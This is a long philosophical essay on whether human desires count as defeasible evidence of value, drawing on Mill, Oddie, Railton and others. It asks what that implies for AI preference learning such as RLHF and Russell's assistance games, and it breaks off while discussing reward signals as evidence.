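# Human desires as evidence of value, and whether this justifies learning from preferences

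## What desires, choices and preference learning are

If human desires are evidence of value, then a person's wanting something gives some reason to think it is good, though further facts can weaken or cancel that reason. The philosophers Graham Oddie and Peter Railton have each defended a version of this claim. Engineers who train AI systems work with an idea that sounds similar. In a family of methods called preference learning, they collect records of what people choose, fit a model to the records and use the model to steer what a system does. Whether the claim about desires implies that training on people's choices teaches machines what is good depends on distinctions that everyday speech blurs.

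### Four things that come apart

Mara is lying in bed at half past midnight, watching short videos on her phone. She has an exam at nine and has slept badly all week. For half an hour she has wanted to stop watching, but each time a video ends she swipes to the next. If a friend asked how she would rather spend the next hour, she would put finishing her novel first, sleep second and more videos last, though sleep would do her the most good.

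Mara chooses another video, desires to stop, prefers the novel to all her other options, and would be best off asleep. The company that runs the app sees only her choices, through choice data such as its log of the forty-one videos she watched to the end.

A desire is a state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes it by its usual effects: someone who wants tea tends to make some, feels the urge to if she can't, likes the thought of it and finds that tea seems a good idea. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects is essential. The most common theory is that a desire is a disposition to act, but even on that theory a desire need not lead to action. A woman can crave a mango when she has none left and doesn't feel up to going to the shop. People also seem to want things that no action could bring about, such as never having been born. Observing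 only what people do will miss both kinds of desire.

Mara presumably has some desire to see the next video too, or she would not scroll to it. The philosopher Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, distinguishes two senses of "desire". A genuine desire involves real attraction to what is desired. A behavioural desire is only whatever disposes a person to act, as when someone who loathes the dentist goes anyway. An observer who sees the patient walk into the surgery can safely infer a behavioural desire, but would be badly wrong to infer a genuine one.

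A preference ranks one thing against another. You can want a glass of water without comparing it to anything, but you can only prefer it to something else. Fanciullo's example is a person who wants a cold drink and also wants to catch a flight. She may have no preference between them until she learns that fetching the drink means missing the plane. On his account, preferences arise from desires and aversions, so an observer can learn something about a person's desires from her preferences. A preference is also a fact about the person who holds it. "Mara prefers the novel to sleep" describes Mara, and it can be true even if sleep is better than the novel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out that logicians often use the same symbols for "prefers" and "is better than", which makes the two easy to confuse.

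Choices are actions. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choices, without reference to mental states. Most economists have not gone that far, and an example from the same encyclopedia entry helps explain why. Erna, a dinner guest, is offered a fruit basket that holds only one apple, and she politely leaves it. If the basket had also held an orange, she would have taken the apple. Someone who saw only what she did that evening would conclude that she would rather have no fruit than an apple.

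Value is what is in fact good, either for a particular person or overall, and the two can differ. If someone prefers to take on a harm in another person's place and does so, she gets what she prefers but ends up worse off, though things may have gone better overall.

### Evidence that can lose its force

A fact is evidence for a claim when the fact is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* gives the general version, the law of likelihood: evidence *e* supports a hypothesis *h* over a rival exactly when *e* is more probable given *h* than given the rival. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the support is. With "not *h*" as the rival, the ratio is

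$$\frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}$$

A ratio of 1 means that *e* is not evidence for or against *h*. The odds you should give *h* after learning *e* are the odds you gave it beforehand multiplied by the ratio.

Suppose a visitor thinks there is a 10% chance that the walls in a flat's hall are red, which is odds of 1 to 9. She opens the door and the walls look red. If red walls look red 95% of the time and other walls look red 1% of the time (these numbers are made up), walls that are red are 95 times as likely to look red as walls that aren't. This multiplies her odds by 95, to 95 to 9, a probability of about 91%.

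That conclusion is reasonable but defeasible, meaning that she might have to give it up when she learns more. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the epistemologist John Pollock says that reasoning is defeasible when new information can force you to retract the conclusion without making you give up any of your premises. The visitor's premise, that the wall looked red to her, will still be true whatever she learns next.

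Pollock distinguished two ways new information can remove the justification for a conclusion. One is a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think the conclusion is false. Suppose the landlord shows the visitor a receipt for white paint, and such a receipt is 100 times more likely if the wall isn't red. Her odds that the wall is red drop to 95 to 900, which puts the probability back at just under 10%.

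An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the original evidence is not a reliable sign of the conclusion in these circumstances. Suppose that instead of a receipt, the visitor notices a red lamp overhead. Under the lamp, a white wall would look red as often as a red wall does, say 95% of the time. The ratio was 95 and is now 1, so she is back at exactly 10%. The lamp gives her no reason to think that the wall is some other colour, since red walls also look red under red lamps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* traces the red lamp example to Roderick Chisholm.

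The two figures are almost the same, but the visitor's position is quite different in each case. After she sees the receipt, the look of the wall is still evidence that it is red, though stronger evidence outweighs it. Under the lamp, the look is no evidence that the wall is red, so reports of a red wall from fifty friends standing under the same lamp would add nothing.

Defeat can also be partial. A faintly pink bulb might cut the ratio from 95 to 5, which would leave her at about 36%. McGrath (2021), in *Undercutting Defeat*, counts both partial and total loss of support as defeat, and gives an example involving testimony. A reader believes a Buzzfeed report that an official suborned perjury. Independent reports from two major newspapers that the official did no such thing would rebut the story. Learning that Buzzfeed's reporters relied on one anonymous source with a personal stake would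 undercut it, though the official might still be guilty.

Most epistemologists accept the distinction, but there is a dispute about its details that bears on desire. Scott Sturgeon argues that an undercutter works only on someone who has a view about what her belief rests on. His example, as revised by McGrath, is a milk taster who thinks she goes by taste alone but actually goes by smell alone. She then hears, wrongly, that she is hallucinating smells. Sturgeon thinks she can go on trusting her verdict because she sees no connection between it and her sense of smell. McGrath replies that Pollock's account still holds wherever a person infers one thing from another, but he concedes that it has a problem with beliefs that involve no inference. Pollock's definitions therefore suit a machine that infers preferences from choices. They may not suit Mara, who may not be inferring anything if wanting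 is as much like seeing as Oddie believes.

### How preference learning works

The best-known kind of preference learning trains chatbots. It starts from a language model that can already write passable answers, and then goes roughly like this:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question and a person marks the better one. Many people do this for many questions.
2. Engineers fit a reward model, a function that takes an answer and returns a number. They adjust it until the answers people picked mostly get higher numbers than the answers people passed over. The fitting relies on a choice model, an assumption about how preferences, beliefs and mistakes together produce choices.
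3. The language model writes a great many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards the kinds of answer that score well. No person needs to read these answers.

The data from the first step record which answer the rater chose, but not why. The record is the same whether the rater chose an answer because it was correct, because it was long and looked thorough, or because the rater was tired and the left-hand box was nearer.

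This procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the system's own outputs and the system trains on a reward fitted to their judgments. In inverse reinforcement learning, an older, related method, the learner instead observes people doing a task of their own, such as driving to work, and looks for the reward function that best explains what they do. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that both methods treat human behaviour as an approximate attempt to maximise a reward. They find a similar assumption in recommender systems, where many researchers presume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one she finds most rewarding.

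Developers still widely use human comparisons in 2026, alongside other kinds of feedback. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes both RLHF and direct preference optimization, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, as standard tools. Developers can also replace the human raters with an AI system, sometimes guided by a list of written principles. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) says they do this because human labelling is a bottleneck. For mathematics and code, developers can check whether a solution is right or a program passes its tests, and use the result as the reward. Many other tasks have no clear right answer to check against, as *RubricHub* (2026) points out. For those tasks developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that an AI judge scores one by one and combines into a single number. According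 to *JudgmentBench*, rubrics and preference comparisons are now the two dominant kinds of feedback for training language models where nobody can check the answer.

These methods depend on people's preferences to different degrees. Whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on what anyone wants. But *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that being able to check an answer doesn't settle what to reward or by how much, and developers may want to reward style or brevity as well as correctness. Those decisions depend on somebody's preferences. A person who writes a rubric has to state what a good answer contains, which is closer to a judgment about value than simply picking the better of two answers. Comparisons made by AI raters don't come from anyone's desires, so any connection to human desires must be through the written principles and human data that shaped the rater.

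### Two claims and the gap between them

Oddie holds that to want something is for it to seem good to you, much as a rose seems red, and that this seeming can be mistaken. In *Value, Reality and Desire*, a review of Oddie's book of the same name, Chappell (2007) summarises the thesis as the claim that desires are experiences of value. Oddie also calls them value appearances. According to Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, Railton thinks that people can learn what to want by comparing what they expected with how things turned out.

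In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell restates three principles for building AI from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour." Russell means literally that behaviour is evidence of preferences. In the assistance games that make his proposal precise, a human knows what she wants from the outcome, but a robot doesn't. The robot starts with a probability distribution over what she might want and updates it as they interact. Russell allows that people act irrationally and sometimes don't know their own preferences, and he cites extensions of the model for both.

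None of the three principles contains the words "good" or "value", and someone could accept all of them and still think that people mostly want rubbish. Russell's machine can work without an answer to whether people want good things, because its objective is to satisfy their preferences regardless of value. Someone could also agree with Oddie about desire but think that behaviour is a hopeless guide to it. So anyone who cites Oddie or Railton in support of preference learning needs two inferences to get from Mara's forty-one videos to a conclusion about what is good, one from her choices to her desires and another from her desires to value.

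The two inferences can fail for different reasons. If the app started the next video by itself while Mara was in the kitchen, the log is no sign that she wanted to see it. If she did want to see it, but only because she was so tired that anything effortless appealed to her, the log correctly indicates her desire, but the desire is a poor sign of what is good for her.

Combining the two steps also weakens the evidence. Suppose Mara wants 80% of the videos that would be good for her to watch and 40% of the others, a ratio of 2. Suppose she watches 90% of the videos she wants and 30% of those she doesn't, a ratio of 3. If a video's being good for her affects whether she watches it only by affecting whether she wants it, she will watch 78% of the good videos and 54% of the others. The combined ratio is about 1.4, lower than for either step alone. If she wanted the good videos and the others equally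 often, the combined ratio would be 1, even if the app's log perfectly recorded what she wanted.

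## How a desire could be evidence that its object is good

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill argues that happiness is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. He writes in the fourth chapter that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and that in the same way, people's desiring a thing is "the sole evidence" that it is desirable. He concludes that because everyone desires their own happiness, each person's happiness is a good to that person.

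Sayre-McCord's *Mill's “Proof” of the Principle of Utility* opens its defence of Mill's notorious passage by asking how many serious mistakes a brilliant philosopher can make in a single paragraph. The mistake that G. E. Moore made famous in 1903 is the comparison of "desirable" with "visible", and 1000-Word Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill’s Proof of the Principle of Utility* (2019) still includes it among the criticisms. "Visible" means able to be seen, so seeing a thing shows that it is visible. But "desirable", in the sense Mill needs, means worth desiring, and the fact that people want cigarettes shows only that it is possible to want them.

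Mill called people's desires "evidence" of what is desirable, and he begins the chapter by granting that claims about ultimate ends can't be proved in the ordinary sense. This objection would defeat his argument if he were defining "desirable", or deducing what is desirable from what people desire. But smoke is evidence of fire although "fire" doesn't mean "smoke". In the same way, people's wanting happiness could be evidence that it is worth wanting, even though "worth wanting" doesn't mean "wanted".

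Mill still needs a reason to think that desires are evidence of anything. In *Mill's Proof and the Guise of the Good*, Orsi draws one from the guise of the good, an old doctrine that whatever we desire appears good to us in some way. If so, happiness appears desirable to anyone who desires it, and how things appear is normally defeasible evidence of how they are. Orsi credits Sayre-McCord with a version that uses colour as the parallel. If a thing looks red, we can infer that it is red unless something defeats the inference. But Mill's own parallel was with visibility, and things don't look visible. Orsi therefore reads "visible" as "really there to be seen", so that in both cases Mill moves from an appearance to the matching reality.

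The repaired argument is weaker than the one Mill wanted, because it isn't conclusive and doesn't show that desire is the "sole" evidence that something is desirable. Orsi asks us to imagine that nobody felt any aversion to destroying trees for fun, and wonders whether there might still be other evidence that it is undesirable. Mill himself restricts the claim later in the chapter. He points out that people go on doing things out of habit after they have stopped desiring them, and that what results from habit "affords no presumption of being intrinsically good". Mara's thirtieth swipe may be an example of such a habit.

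### Oddie's argument from appearances

Graham Oddie gives the same line of thought a full defence. Its core is short:

1. If something appears to a person to be a certain way, she has a defeasible reason to judge that it is that way.
2. To desire something is for it to appear good, in some way or other.
3. So a person who desires something has a defeasible reason to judge that it is good.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and anyone who trusts what they see already relies on something like premise 1. Almost all the dispute is about premise 2, the claim that desires are appearances of value.

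Oddie thinks any theory of value needs data of this kind. Purely formal rules, such as the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C then A is better than C, can't rule out the possibility that nothing is better than anything else. Something has to give people a reason to think pleasure is better than pain. Without value appearances, he argues, we would have to work values out by pure reason or posit a mysterious faculty of intuition. Desires and aversions, by contrast, are familiar, and everybody has plenty of them.

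He takes desires to be appearances rather than judgments partly because a judgment itself needs support. If wanting the novel were just judging it to be good, Mara's desire couldn't support that judgment, because a claim can't support itself. An experience can support a belief because having the experience doesn't commit you to the belief. A white rose looks pink through tinted glasses even to someone who knows it is white. Desires are similarly independent of judgments about what is good. A drunk man may want another drink while knowing that alcohol is distorting his desires, and a filmgoer may believe a good critic who says a film is worth seeing but have no desire to see it.

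Oddie also uses animals to argue that a desire need not involve a judgment that its object is good. His cat, Cloudy, wants his bowl filled, but it would be odd to say that Cloudy judges a full bowl to be good. The bowl can look empty to Cloudy even if he has no concept of emptiness, and Oddie suggests that its emptiness can similarly seem bad to him even if he has no concept of badness.

A desire that was only a disposition to act would not be evidence that its object is good either. Warren Quinn imagined a man, Radioman, who turns on every radio he sees, though he doesn't want to hear anything and gets nothing out of it. Oddie adds a Radiowoman, who does the same because a radio's being on seems good to her. Radioman's behaviour gives nobody, including him, a reason to think it good that radios are on. Radiowoman's desire does give her a reason, but she would lose it if she learned that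 a demon had planted the desire in her. She would then know that her desires about radios are systematic illusions, so the demon is an undercutting defeater, like the red lamp in the hall.

In his 2005 book, Oddie defended premise 2 by arguing that a thing we desire appears to us as needing to be pursued, and that the good just is what needs to be pursued, so the thing appears good. By 2017 he thought this inference was a fallacy. The morning star appears to be the brightest body in the morning sky, and that body is also the brightest in the evening sky, but it doesn't follow that the morning star appears to be the brightest body in the evening sky.

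Oddie's replacement argument starts from the idea that a thing is good exactly when it is fitting to favour it. He then works out what favouring must be like for that to be true. Suppose a demon will bring about something terrible unless you admire him. You ought to admire him, but he isn't admirable, so a fitting attitude can't just be one you ought to have. Oddie takes "fitting" to mean accurate. An attitude can only be accurate if it represents its object as being a certain way, so favouring a thing must represent it as good.

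There could be a world that contains happy egrets but in which nobody ever favours anything. That world would have some degree of value, so some degree of favouring must fit it. If favouring a state of affairs required believing it to be actual, you could favour the egret world only while believing that nobody favours anything, which is incoherent. So favouring can't require belief. Oddie needs a state that represents things as good, involves no belief and moves people towards what it represents, and he thinks desire is the simplest candidate. The argument won't persuade anyone who rejects the link between being good and being fitting to favour. Oddie also grants that certain emotions might be value appearances too.

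### Why people want different things

Oddie argues that experiences of value depend on where a person stands, even though overall value doesn't vary with who is looking. A tower looks huge from the square below it and tiny from the hills, and neither look is a mistake. Similarly, two fathers watching the same race may each badly want his own daughter to win. On his view, neither has to be under an illusion, because each father is closer to his own daughter and so her winning seems better to him. In a passage that Chappell quotes and calls rich and promising, Oddie writes that experiences of value "not only can but should be perspectival".

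We know how apparent size shrinks with distance, so a surveyor can reconcile two different views of the same tower. When desires are compared to views of value from different positions, the corresponding rule is much less clear, as is what would count as distance. Without such a rule, any desire, even a mistaken one, could be excused as a difference in perspective.

If desires are data, people can try to improve the data by discounting desires they formed while drunk or biased, and by learning more about the things they want. Oddie describes desires as "theory-laden", according to McCormack (2023) in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*. McCormack develops this idea with examples, such as a vegan who wants some marshmallows, learns that they contain gelatine, and at once finds the thought of them repulsive. Her new aversion is better data than her old desire because it responds to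 what marshmallows are made of. But people need grounds for discounting a desire other than its conflict with what they already think good. Otherwise, desires could never correct people's opinions about value.

### What the evidence is worth if value is real, made by desire or absent

Oddie (2017) stresses that his thesis about desire is neutral on what value is. It is compatible with realism (facts about value don't reduce to facts about desire), idealism (they do) and nihilism (nothing has any value), although the evidence looks very different under each.

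In his 2005 book, Oddie defended a robust realism on which values causally affect people through their experiences. For a realist, desires can be wrong, and their strength as evidence depends on how much more often people want good things than other things. That difference might be large, or there might be none.

On the crudest form of idealism, whatever someone wants is good because she wants it, so her desire would be conclusive. "Evidence" is a strange word for this, since the desire makes its object good rather than indicating that it is. On subtler forms, value depends on what everybody wants taken together, or on what people would want after reflection. One person's desire is then fallible evidence of value, much as one voter's choice is evidence of who will win an election.

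Oddie concedes that if nihilism is right and nothing is good, desires may give only the illusion of reasons. Someone certain of nihilism gives "sleep is good" odds of zero, and no desire can raise them, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Someone who gives nihilism a 30% chance, and thinks people would want the same things if it were true, can never be more than 70% confident that sleep is good, however many people want to sleep.

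Premise 2 is easier to accept because it is neutral. But a realist and a nihilist could agree on every detail of what wanting is like, so premise 2 can't settle how strong the evidence is.

### Wanting what doesn't seem good

Chappell tests the thesis against two villains. Shakespeare's Iago sees another man's goodness and hates him for it: "He hath a daily beauty in his life / That makes me ugly". (Chappell takes the man to be Othello, but in the play it is Cassio.) Something appears good to Iago, but he doesn't desire it. Oddie can accept this, because premise 2 is only that whatever we desire must appear good. In 2017 Oddie calls the converse, that we desire everything that appears good, implausible.

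Milton's Satan is a harder case, because he says "Evil, be thou my good" and seems to desire the very thing he experiences as evil. Oddie replies that Satan can desire what he *believes* to be evil, but that desiring what he *experiences* as evil is close to a contradiction unless he is in inner conflict. Chappell finds this awkward and suggests the weaker claim that desiring something is typically experiencing it as good, with exceptions for pure malice and envy.

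Desires can be evidence of value even if only some of them come with an appearance of goodness, just as smoke is evidence of fire even though some smoke comes from machines. But the evidence is then harder for other people to use. Satan may be able to tell which of his desires come with this appearance, whereas someone who learns only that he wants the fall of man can't tell whether that desire does.

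The philosophers Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker argue against theories that imply that whenever someone desires a thing, she is evaluating it positively at that moment. Some of their cases resemble Iago. In one of their cases, Pollyanna is an incurable optimist wrongly sentenced to six years in prison. She keeps thinking of all the reading she will get done, but she still doesn't want to go.

Döring and Eker's example of Pauline is a better test of premise 2. Pauline loves cinema and has a strong desire to see a new French film. The critics disagree about it, and several recent French films have let her down. She has no idea whether this one is bad, and if it is, she will regard the evening as a terrible waste of time. Döring and Eker conclude that watching the film doesn't seem good to her, although she wants to watch it. A defender of Oddie can reply that the film need only seem good in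 some way, and that a chance of seeing a masterpiece does. Döring and Eker would call Pauline's state ambivalence. It is hard to know what could settle this, since Pauline is fictional and both sides rely on claims about how things seem to her.

Döring and Eker's objection from standing desires doesn't have this problem. Most people want to live long and healthy lives, and they still want this during dreamless sleep, when nothing appears good to them. Döring and Eker add that a huge number of desires are like this, and that standing desires, rather than felt ones, are behind most of what people do intentionally. One could reply that a standing desire is a disposition for the thing to appear good when it comes to mind. They answer that someone may have this disposition for an hour without the thing ever appearing good to them, and for that hour they desire it without evaluating it.

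This looks like a good objection to the claim that every desire is an appearance, but a narrower version of the argument about evidence survives. McCormack (2022), in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons and the Guise of the Good*, applies a similar account only to felt desires. A standing desire might then provide some evidence of value through the felt desires it tends to produce, just as a visitor who remembers a red hall has a reason to think it is red while her eyes are shut. But if Döring and Eker are right about where actions come from, most choices are a step further from any appearance of value.

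They also distinguish desires from mere urges like Radioman's without requiring that people see what they desire as good. On their account, desires, unlike compulsive urges, dispose people to form long-term intentions and fit them into their plans. They add that a man to whom switching on radios seemed good for its own sake would be, if anything, more puzzling than Radioman. If they are right, premise 2 is false. Desire and value might still be connected, but the connection would need another source, such as the way experience trains people's desires.

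### Whether desires are beliefs

The philosopher Alex Gregory agrees with Oddie that desires concern what is worth doing, but he thinks they are beliefs. On his view, to want a coffee is to believe that you have a reason to drink one, provided that the belief also disposes you to drink it. Gregory's main argument against the view that desires are appearances, as McCormack sets it out, is that desires respond to evidence as beliefs do, whereas visual illusions don't. For example, you might want a coffee, then stop wanting it when you remember that it would be your third before noon and realise that it would make you feel sick. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length, one with arrowheads pointing inwards and the other with arrowheads pointing outwards, still look unequal to people who have measured them.

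If Gregory is right, Oddie's argument fails for the person who has the desire, because believing that you have a reason to drink coffee doesn't itself give you a reason to believe it. But if Mara usually has good grounds for her opinions about what to do, other people can treat her belief that she has a reason to sleep as some evidence that she does, as they could with any sensible person's opinion.

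McCormack replies that Gregory treats desires as more reasonable than they are. People often still want a third coffee while fully believing it will make them sick, and we don't find this strange. We expect beliefs to change in response to plain evidence and regard those that don't as exceptions, so a desire that persists despite the evidence behaves more like an appearance than a belief.

In the remaining cases the desire does go away, perhaps because beliefs can sometimes change how things look, as when talk of snakes makes nearby vines look like snakes. Gregory anticipates this reply, noting that telling someone there are no snakes about might have the same effect. The talk then merely causes the appearance, whereas a person who gives up the coffee because of the nausea can say why she did.

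McCormack answers that desires respond to evidence indirectly, through how a person pictures what she wants. For example, someone about to make coffee remembers that she has just brushed her teeth. She now pictures coffee mixed with mint, and the coffee loses its appeal. McCormack thinks ordinary perception can work like this too. A visitor to a eucalyptus forest sees round-leaved saplings and long-leaved adult trees as two species, until a friend explains that this eucalyptus changes its leaves as it grows. After that she sees one species. The explanation has changed what she sees for a good reason, even though she doesn't infer what she sees from it.

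On this account, a separate capacity for feeling the value of things responds to the picture, and it can make mistakes. McCormack suggests that it has a low threshold for pleasure, so bodily appetites produce illusions of value relatively often. It can also respond correctly to a false picture. The vegan who hadn't yet heard about the gelatine wanted the marshmallows as she imagined them, so her desire was poor evidence about the ones in the packet.

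### Awareness and illusion

Oddie holds that desires give only defeasible support. McCormack argues that some give conclusive support. Suppose Ruth is in an aisle seat on a long flight, her legs ache, and she feels an intense desire to stretch them. She seems to know at once that she has a reason to stretch, and it would be odd for her to think that relief is *probably* a reason. But if she felt a desire to drink a can of paint, it would be no evidence that she had a reason to drink it. McCormack accounts for both cases by dividing felt desires into two kinds. Some are an awareness of value, which conclusively justifies the judgment that there is a reason to act. The rest are illusions of value, which the person may ignore.

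But illusions can be convincing. The desire to drink paint is easy to dismiss because Ruth finds it baffling, but Mara's desire for one more video may feel just like an awareness of something good. McCormack can reply that a person may have conclusive grounds without always being able to recognise that she has them. Ruth knows she has made mistakes in similar circumstances, so she should be confident about stretching but still willing to listen to evidence against it.

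Oddie's account helps a passenger across the aisle about as much as McCormack's does. He knows only that Ruth wants to stretch, and he can't tell by reflecting on her desire whether it is awareness of a real reason or an illusion. Unlike Ruth, he needs to know what proportion of such desires are awareness of a real reason. If six in ten are, and the other four are for things there is no reason to do, he should be 60% confident that she has a reason to stretch.

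### What someone else's desire is evidence of

On Oddie's view, a desire gives the person who has it a reason to think its object is good. It arguably doesn't give anyone else the same kind of reason.

The visitor who sees a red wall can believe it is red without first testing her eyes. Any test would rely on her senses, so if she had to test them first, she could never begin. As long as she has no sign of a red lamp, the way the wall looks is reason enough to believe it is red. Her friend on the phone has learned that the wall looks red to her, but he doesn't have that experience himself. How strongly this supports the wall's being red depends on how often red walls look red to her and how often other walls do.

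Mara's sister, awake in the other bed, is in the friend's position. The next video seems good to Mara, and if nothing defeats the appearance, Mara has a reason to judge that it is good. The video doesn't seem good or bad to her sister, who knows only that Mara wants it. Suppose her sister has noticed that Mara wants another video at this hour on nine nights in ten, whether or not it would do her any good. Then her sister learns nothing about what is good for Mara from Mara's wanting one tonight. Suppose she has also noticed that Mara wants to sleep on 80% of the nights when sleep would be best for her and on 20% of the others. Mara is therefore four times as likely to want sleep when it would be best for her as when it wouldn't, so if her sister began with even odds that it would be best tonight, learning that Mara wants to sleep should raise her estimate to 80%. By the next morning Mara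 is an observer too, because the videos no longer appeal to her and she only remembers having wanted them.

Oddie and McCormack already hold views close to parts of this argument. McCormack insists that Ruth's desire itself, rather than her awareness of having it, directly justifies her judgment. Chappell reports that Oddie finds "x is good, but I have no desire for x" odder than "x is good, but he has no desire for x". Oddie's explanation is that a person's value judgments characteristically rest on her own desires rather than on anyone else's.

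Calling desires perceptions doesn't let observers take their reliability for granted. Dennis Stampe, whose 1987 paper Oddie credits with a clear statement of the view that they are perceptions, holds that desires couldn't count as perceptions unless they were at least fairly reliable signs of goodness. If he is right, Mara's sister has to know whether Mara's late-night desires are reliable before she can count them as perceptions. Even a faculty that is fairly reliable overall may be useless late at night.

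Many epistemologists think that we may believe what people tell us without first checking their record. This doesn't let us trust desires in the same way, because wanting a thing isn't telling anyone that it is good. Mara, for example, may well say that the videos are rubbish while reaching for the next one.

An observer therefore needs to know how often people want good things and how often they want things that aren't good. These frequencies depend on how people come to have their desires, and on whether anything in that process favours good things over bad ones, so nobody can infer them from an account of what it is like to want something.

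## How experience could make desires reliable

Experience is the most obvious process that could lead people to desire good things. When people try something and it goes badly, they stop wanting it. Since the 1980s, Railton has been developing this observation into an account of how desires come to track what is good for people.

### Lonnie and the glass of milk

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. He is homesick, but he is also dehydrated, a condition tourists often don't recognise. Milk is hard to digest and would make him feel worse. He would soon recover if he drank clear liquids, but he finds the thought of them distasteful.

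Railton works out what is good for Lonnie by imagining Lonnie-Plus, the same man with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and no faults in his practical reasoning. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were to take Lonnie's place. What Lonnie-Plus wants for himself as he is would be a poor guide, because his needs differ from Lonnie's. Lonnie could use more information, for instance, while Lonnie-Plus already has all of it. Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want clear liquids in Lonnie's place, so those are good for Lonnie. Facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make them good, rather than Lonnie-Plus's approval, and Lonnie-Plus approves because he knows those facts.

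Philosophers still dispute this definition, as Zhuang does in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025). But the rest of the account assumes only that milk is bad for someone in Lonnie's condition.

Lonnie drinks the milk and feels much worse. He then sees a sign for 7-Up at a small shop and, still wanting something familiar, drinks two bottles. He has a few more in his room that night and wakes up feeling much better. The next time he is ill abroad, he looks for 7-Up, or failing that a local lime soda or even the fizzy mineral water he used to scorn. After enough trips, he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill and no longer wants milk. He may never find out why, and Railton's story allows him to have the wrong explanation.

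Railton describes a wants/interests mechanism by which people, through trial and error, tend to keep the wants that they can satisfy and that turn out well for them. He thinks something like it must exist because humans are guided mainly by wants rather than instincts. If meeting their basic needs had felt no better than neglecting them, they wouldn't have survived long. He compares this to the argument that human eyes should be able to pick out things the size of our predators, and grants that both arguments have a "breezy plausibility".

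Suppose someone travelling with Lonnie knows nothing about dehydration. On the first trip, his craving for milk gives her almost no reason to think milk would help, since a homesick man might crave it whether or not it would. On the twelfth trip, he craves soda water. She knows that he has been ill like this eleven times before and that his cravings have gradually shifted towards whatever he drank before he recovered. She therefore has a decent reason to think soda water is good for him, and some reason to try it if she falls ill, since her body probably works much as his does. Lonnie may have craved the milk just as strongly, but his craving for soda water is better evidence because more relevant trials have shaped it.

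Railton infers from this mechanism that people should ordinarily judge their own interests better than outsiders do, and should get better at it with experience. They should also agree most about what is desirable where they are most alike and where trial and error works well. He doesn't claim to know that these predictions are correct, only that they fit what most people think.

### Desire as a forecast

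The 1986 paper is about where wants come from and has less to say about what a want is. Railton returned to that question in a 2012 address, *That Obscure Object, Desire*. According to a reader's summary of the address (2013), he agrees with Quinn that Radioman, who turns on every radio he sees without being attracted to doing so, doesn't have a desire at all. By 2017 Railton had settled on an account of desire with three parts:

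1. The person favours a prospect to some degree, so that she pictures it in an attractive light.
2. This favouring produces an expectation that the prospect will be satisfying or beneficial, along with a matching amount of motivation to bring it about.
3. The favouring then grows or shrinks, depending on whether experience meets, exceeds or disappoints the expectation.

In one of his examples, a lawyer has long wanted to become a partner in a top firm, but her desire fades as she finds out what that life is like.

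The first part resembles Oddie's thesis that desires are value appearances, although Railton thinks some things excite or entice us without seeming *good*. The third part matters most to an observer because it would give desires a tendency to improve.

A simple learning rule shows how this could work:

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + \text{rate} \times (\text{experience} - \text{old estimate})$$

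Suppose Mara expects an evening of short videos to be worth 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, but every such evening is worth 0.2 to her. With a learning rate of 0.5, each evening halves the gap between her estimate and 0.2, so the estimate falls to 0.5 after the first evening, 0.35 after the second and 0.275 after the third. Real evenings vary, so her estimate would hover around 0.2 instead of settling there. A lower rate would make it steadier but slower to change.

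Suppose the app's designers add a feature that raises the signal from every evening of videos by 0.5 without making the evening any better for her. (A drug could have the same effect.) She now registers 0.7, so her estimate goes from 0.8 to 0.75 to 0.725 and settles at 0.7. More evenings won't bring it closer to 0.2, because repetition only averages out errors that go in different directions, and this error is the same every time.

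The feature can put Mara's preferences in the wrong order because it comes with the videos and not with sleep. If something added 0.5 to the learned value of everything she did, the order would still be right. Suppose an early night is worth 0.6 to her and she has learned this correctly. She will now prefer the videos, by 0.7 to 0.6, although their true value is only 0.2.

### Reward as evidence

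The rule depends on "experience", and it isn't obvious what counts as experience in a human being. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx starts from this problem in *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI that researchers also use to model human and animal minds, a number called the reward has two roles. The learner uses it to update its estimates and also tries to get as much of it as possible.

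It is hard to find anything in people that both drives learning and is what they ultimately pursue. The brain has innate signals that respond to things like food, sex and injury, and these are simple enough to drive learning. But if they were also what people ultimately pursue, then science and love would be roundabout ways of triggering them, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that triggered them directly. We treat behaviour like that as pathological, and de Font-Reaulx gives compulsive doomscrolling as an example. Alternatively, reward could consist in achieving the goals people have acquired, such as their children's happiness. But people presumably learned to have those goals, and on the standard picture there must already be a target before learning can happen.

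De Font-Reaulx distinguishes the signal that updates our desires from the quantity the mind tries to maximise. Reward signals update desires by providing evidence about this hidden quantity, which he calls basic value. He compares this to seeing, where the brain uses signals from the retina to estimate distance. On this view, estimates of basic value can also change in other ways. Someone who wants a donut and reads that it contains 600 calories may want it less without taking a bite. And someone who knows that a button is producing the reward signal can discount it, as we discount an optical illusion once we know how it works.

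He also shows that a simple updating rule can still find the right answer, provided that the signal is unbiased. If *o* is the signal and *u* is the basic value of what has just happened, the condition is

$$E[\,o \mid \text{what happened}\,] = u$$

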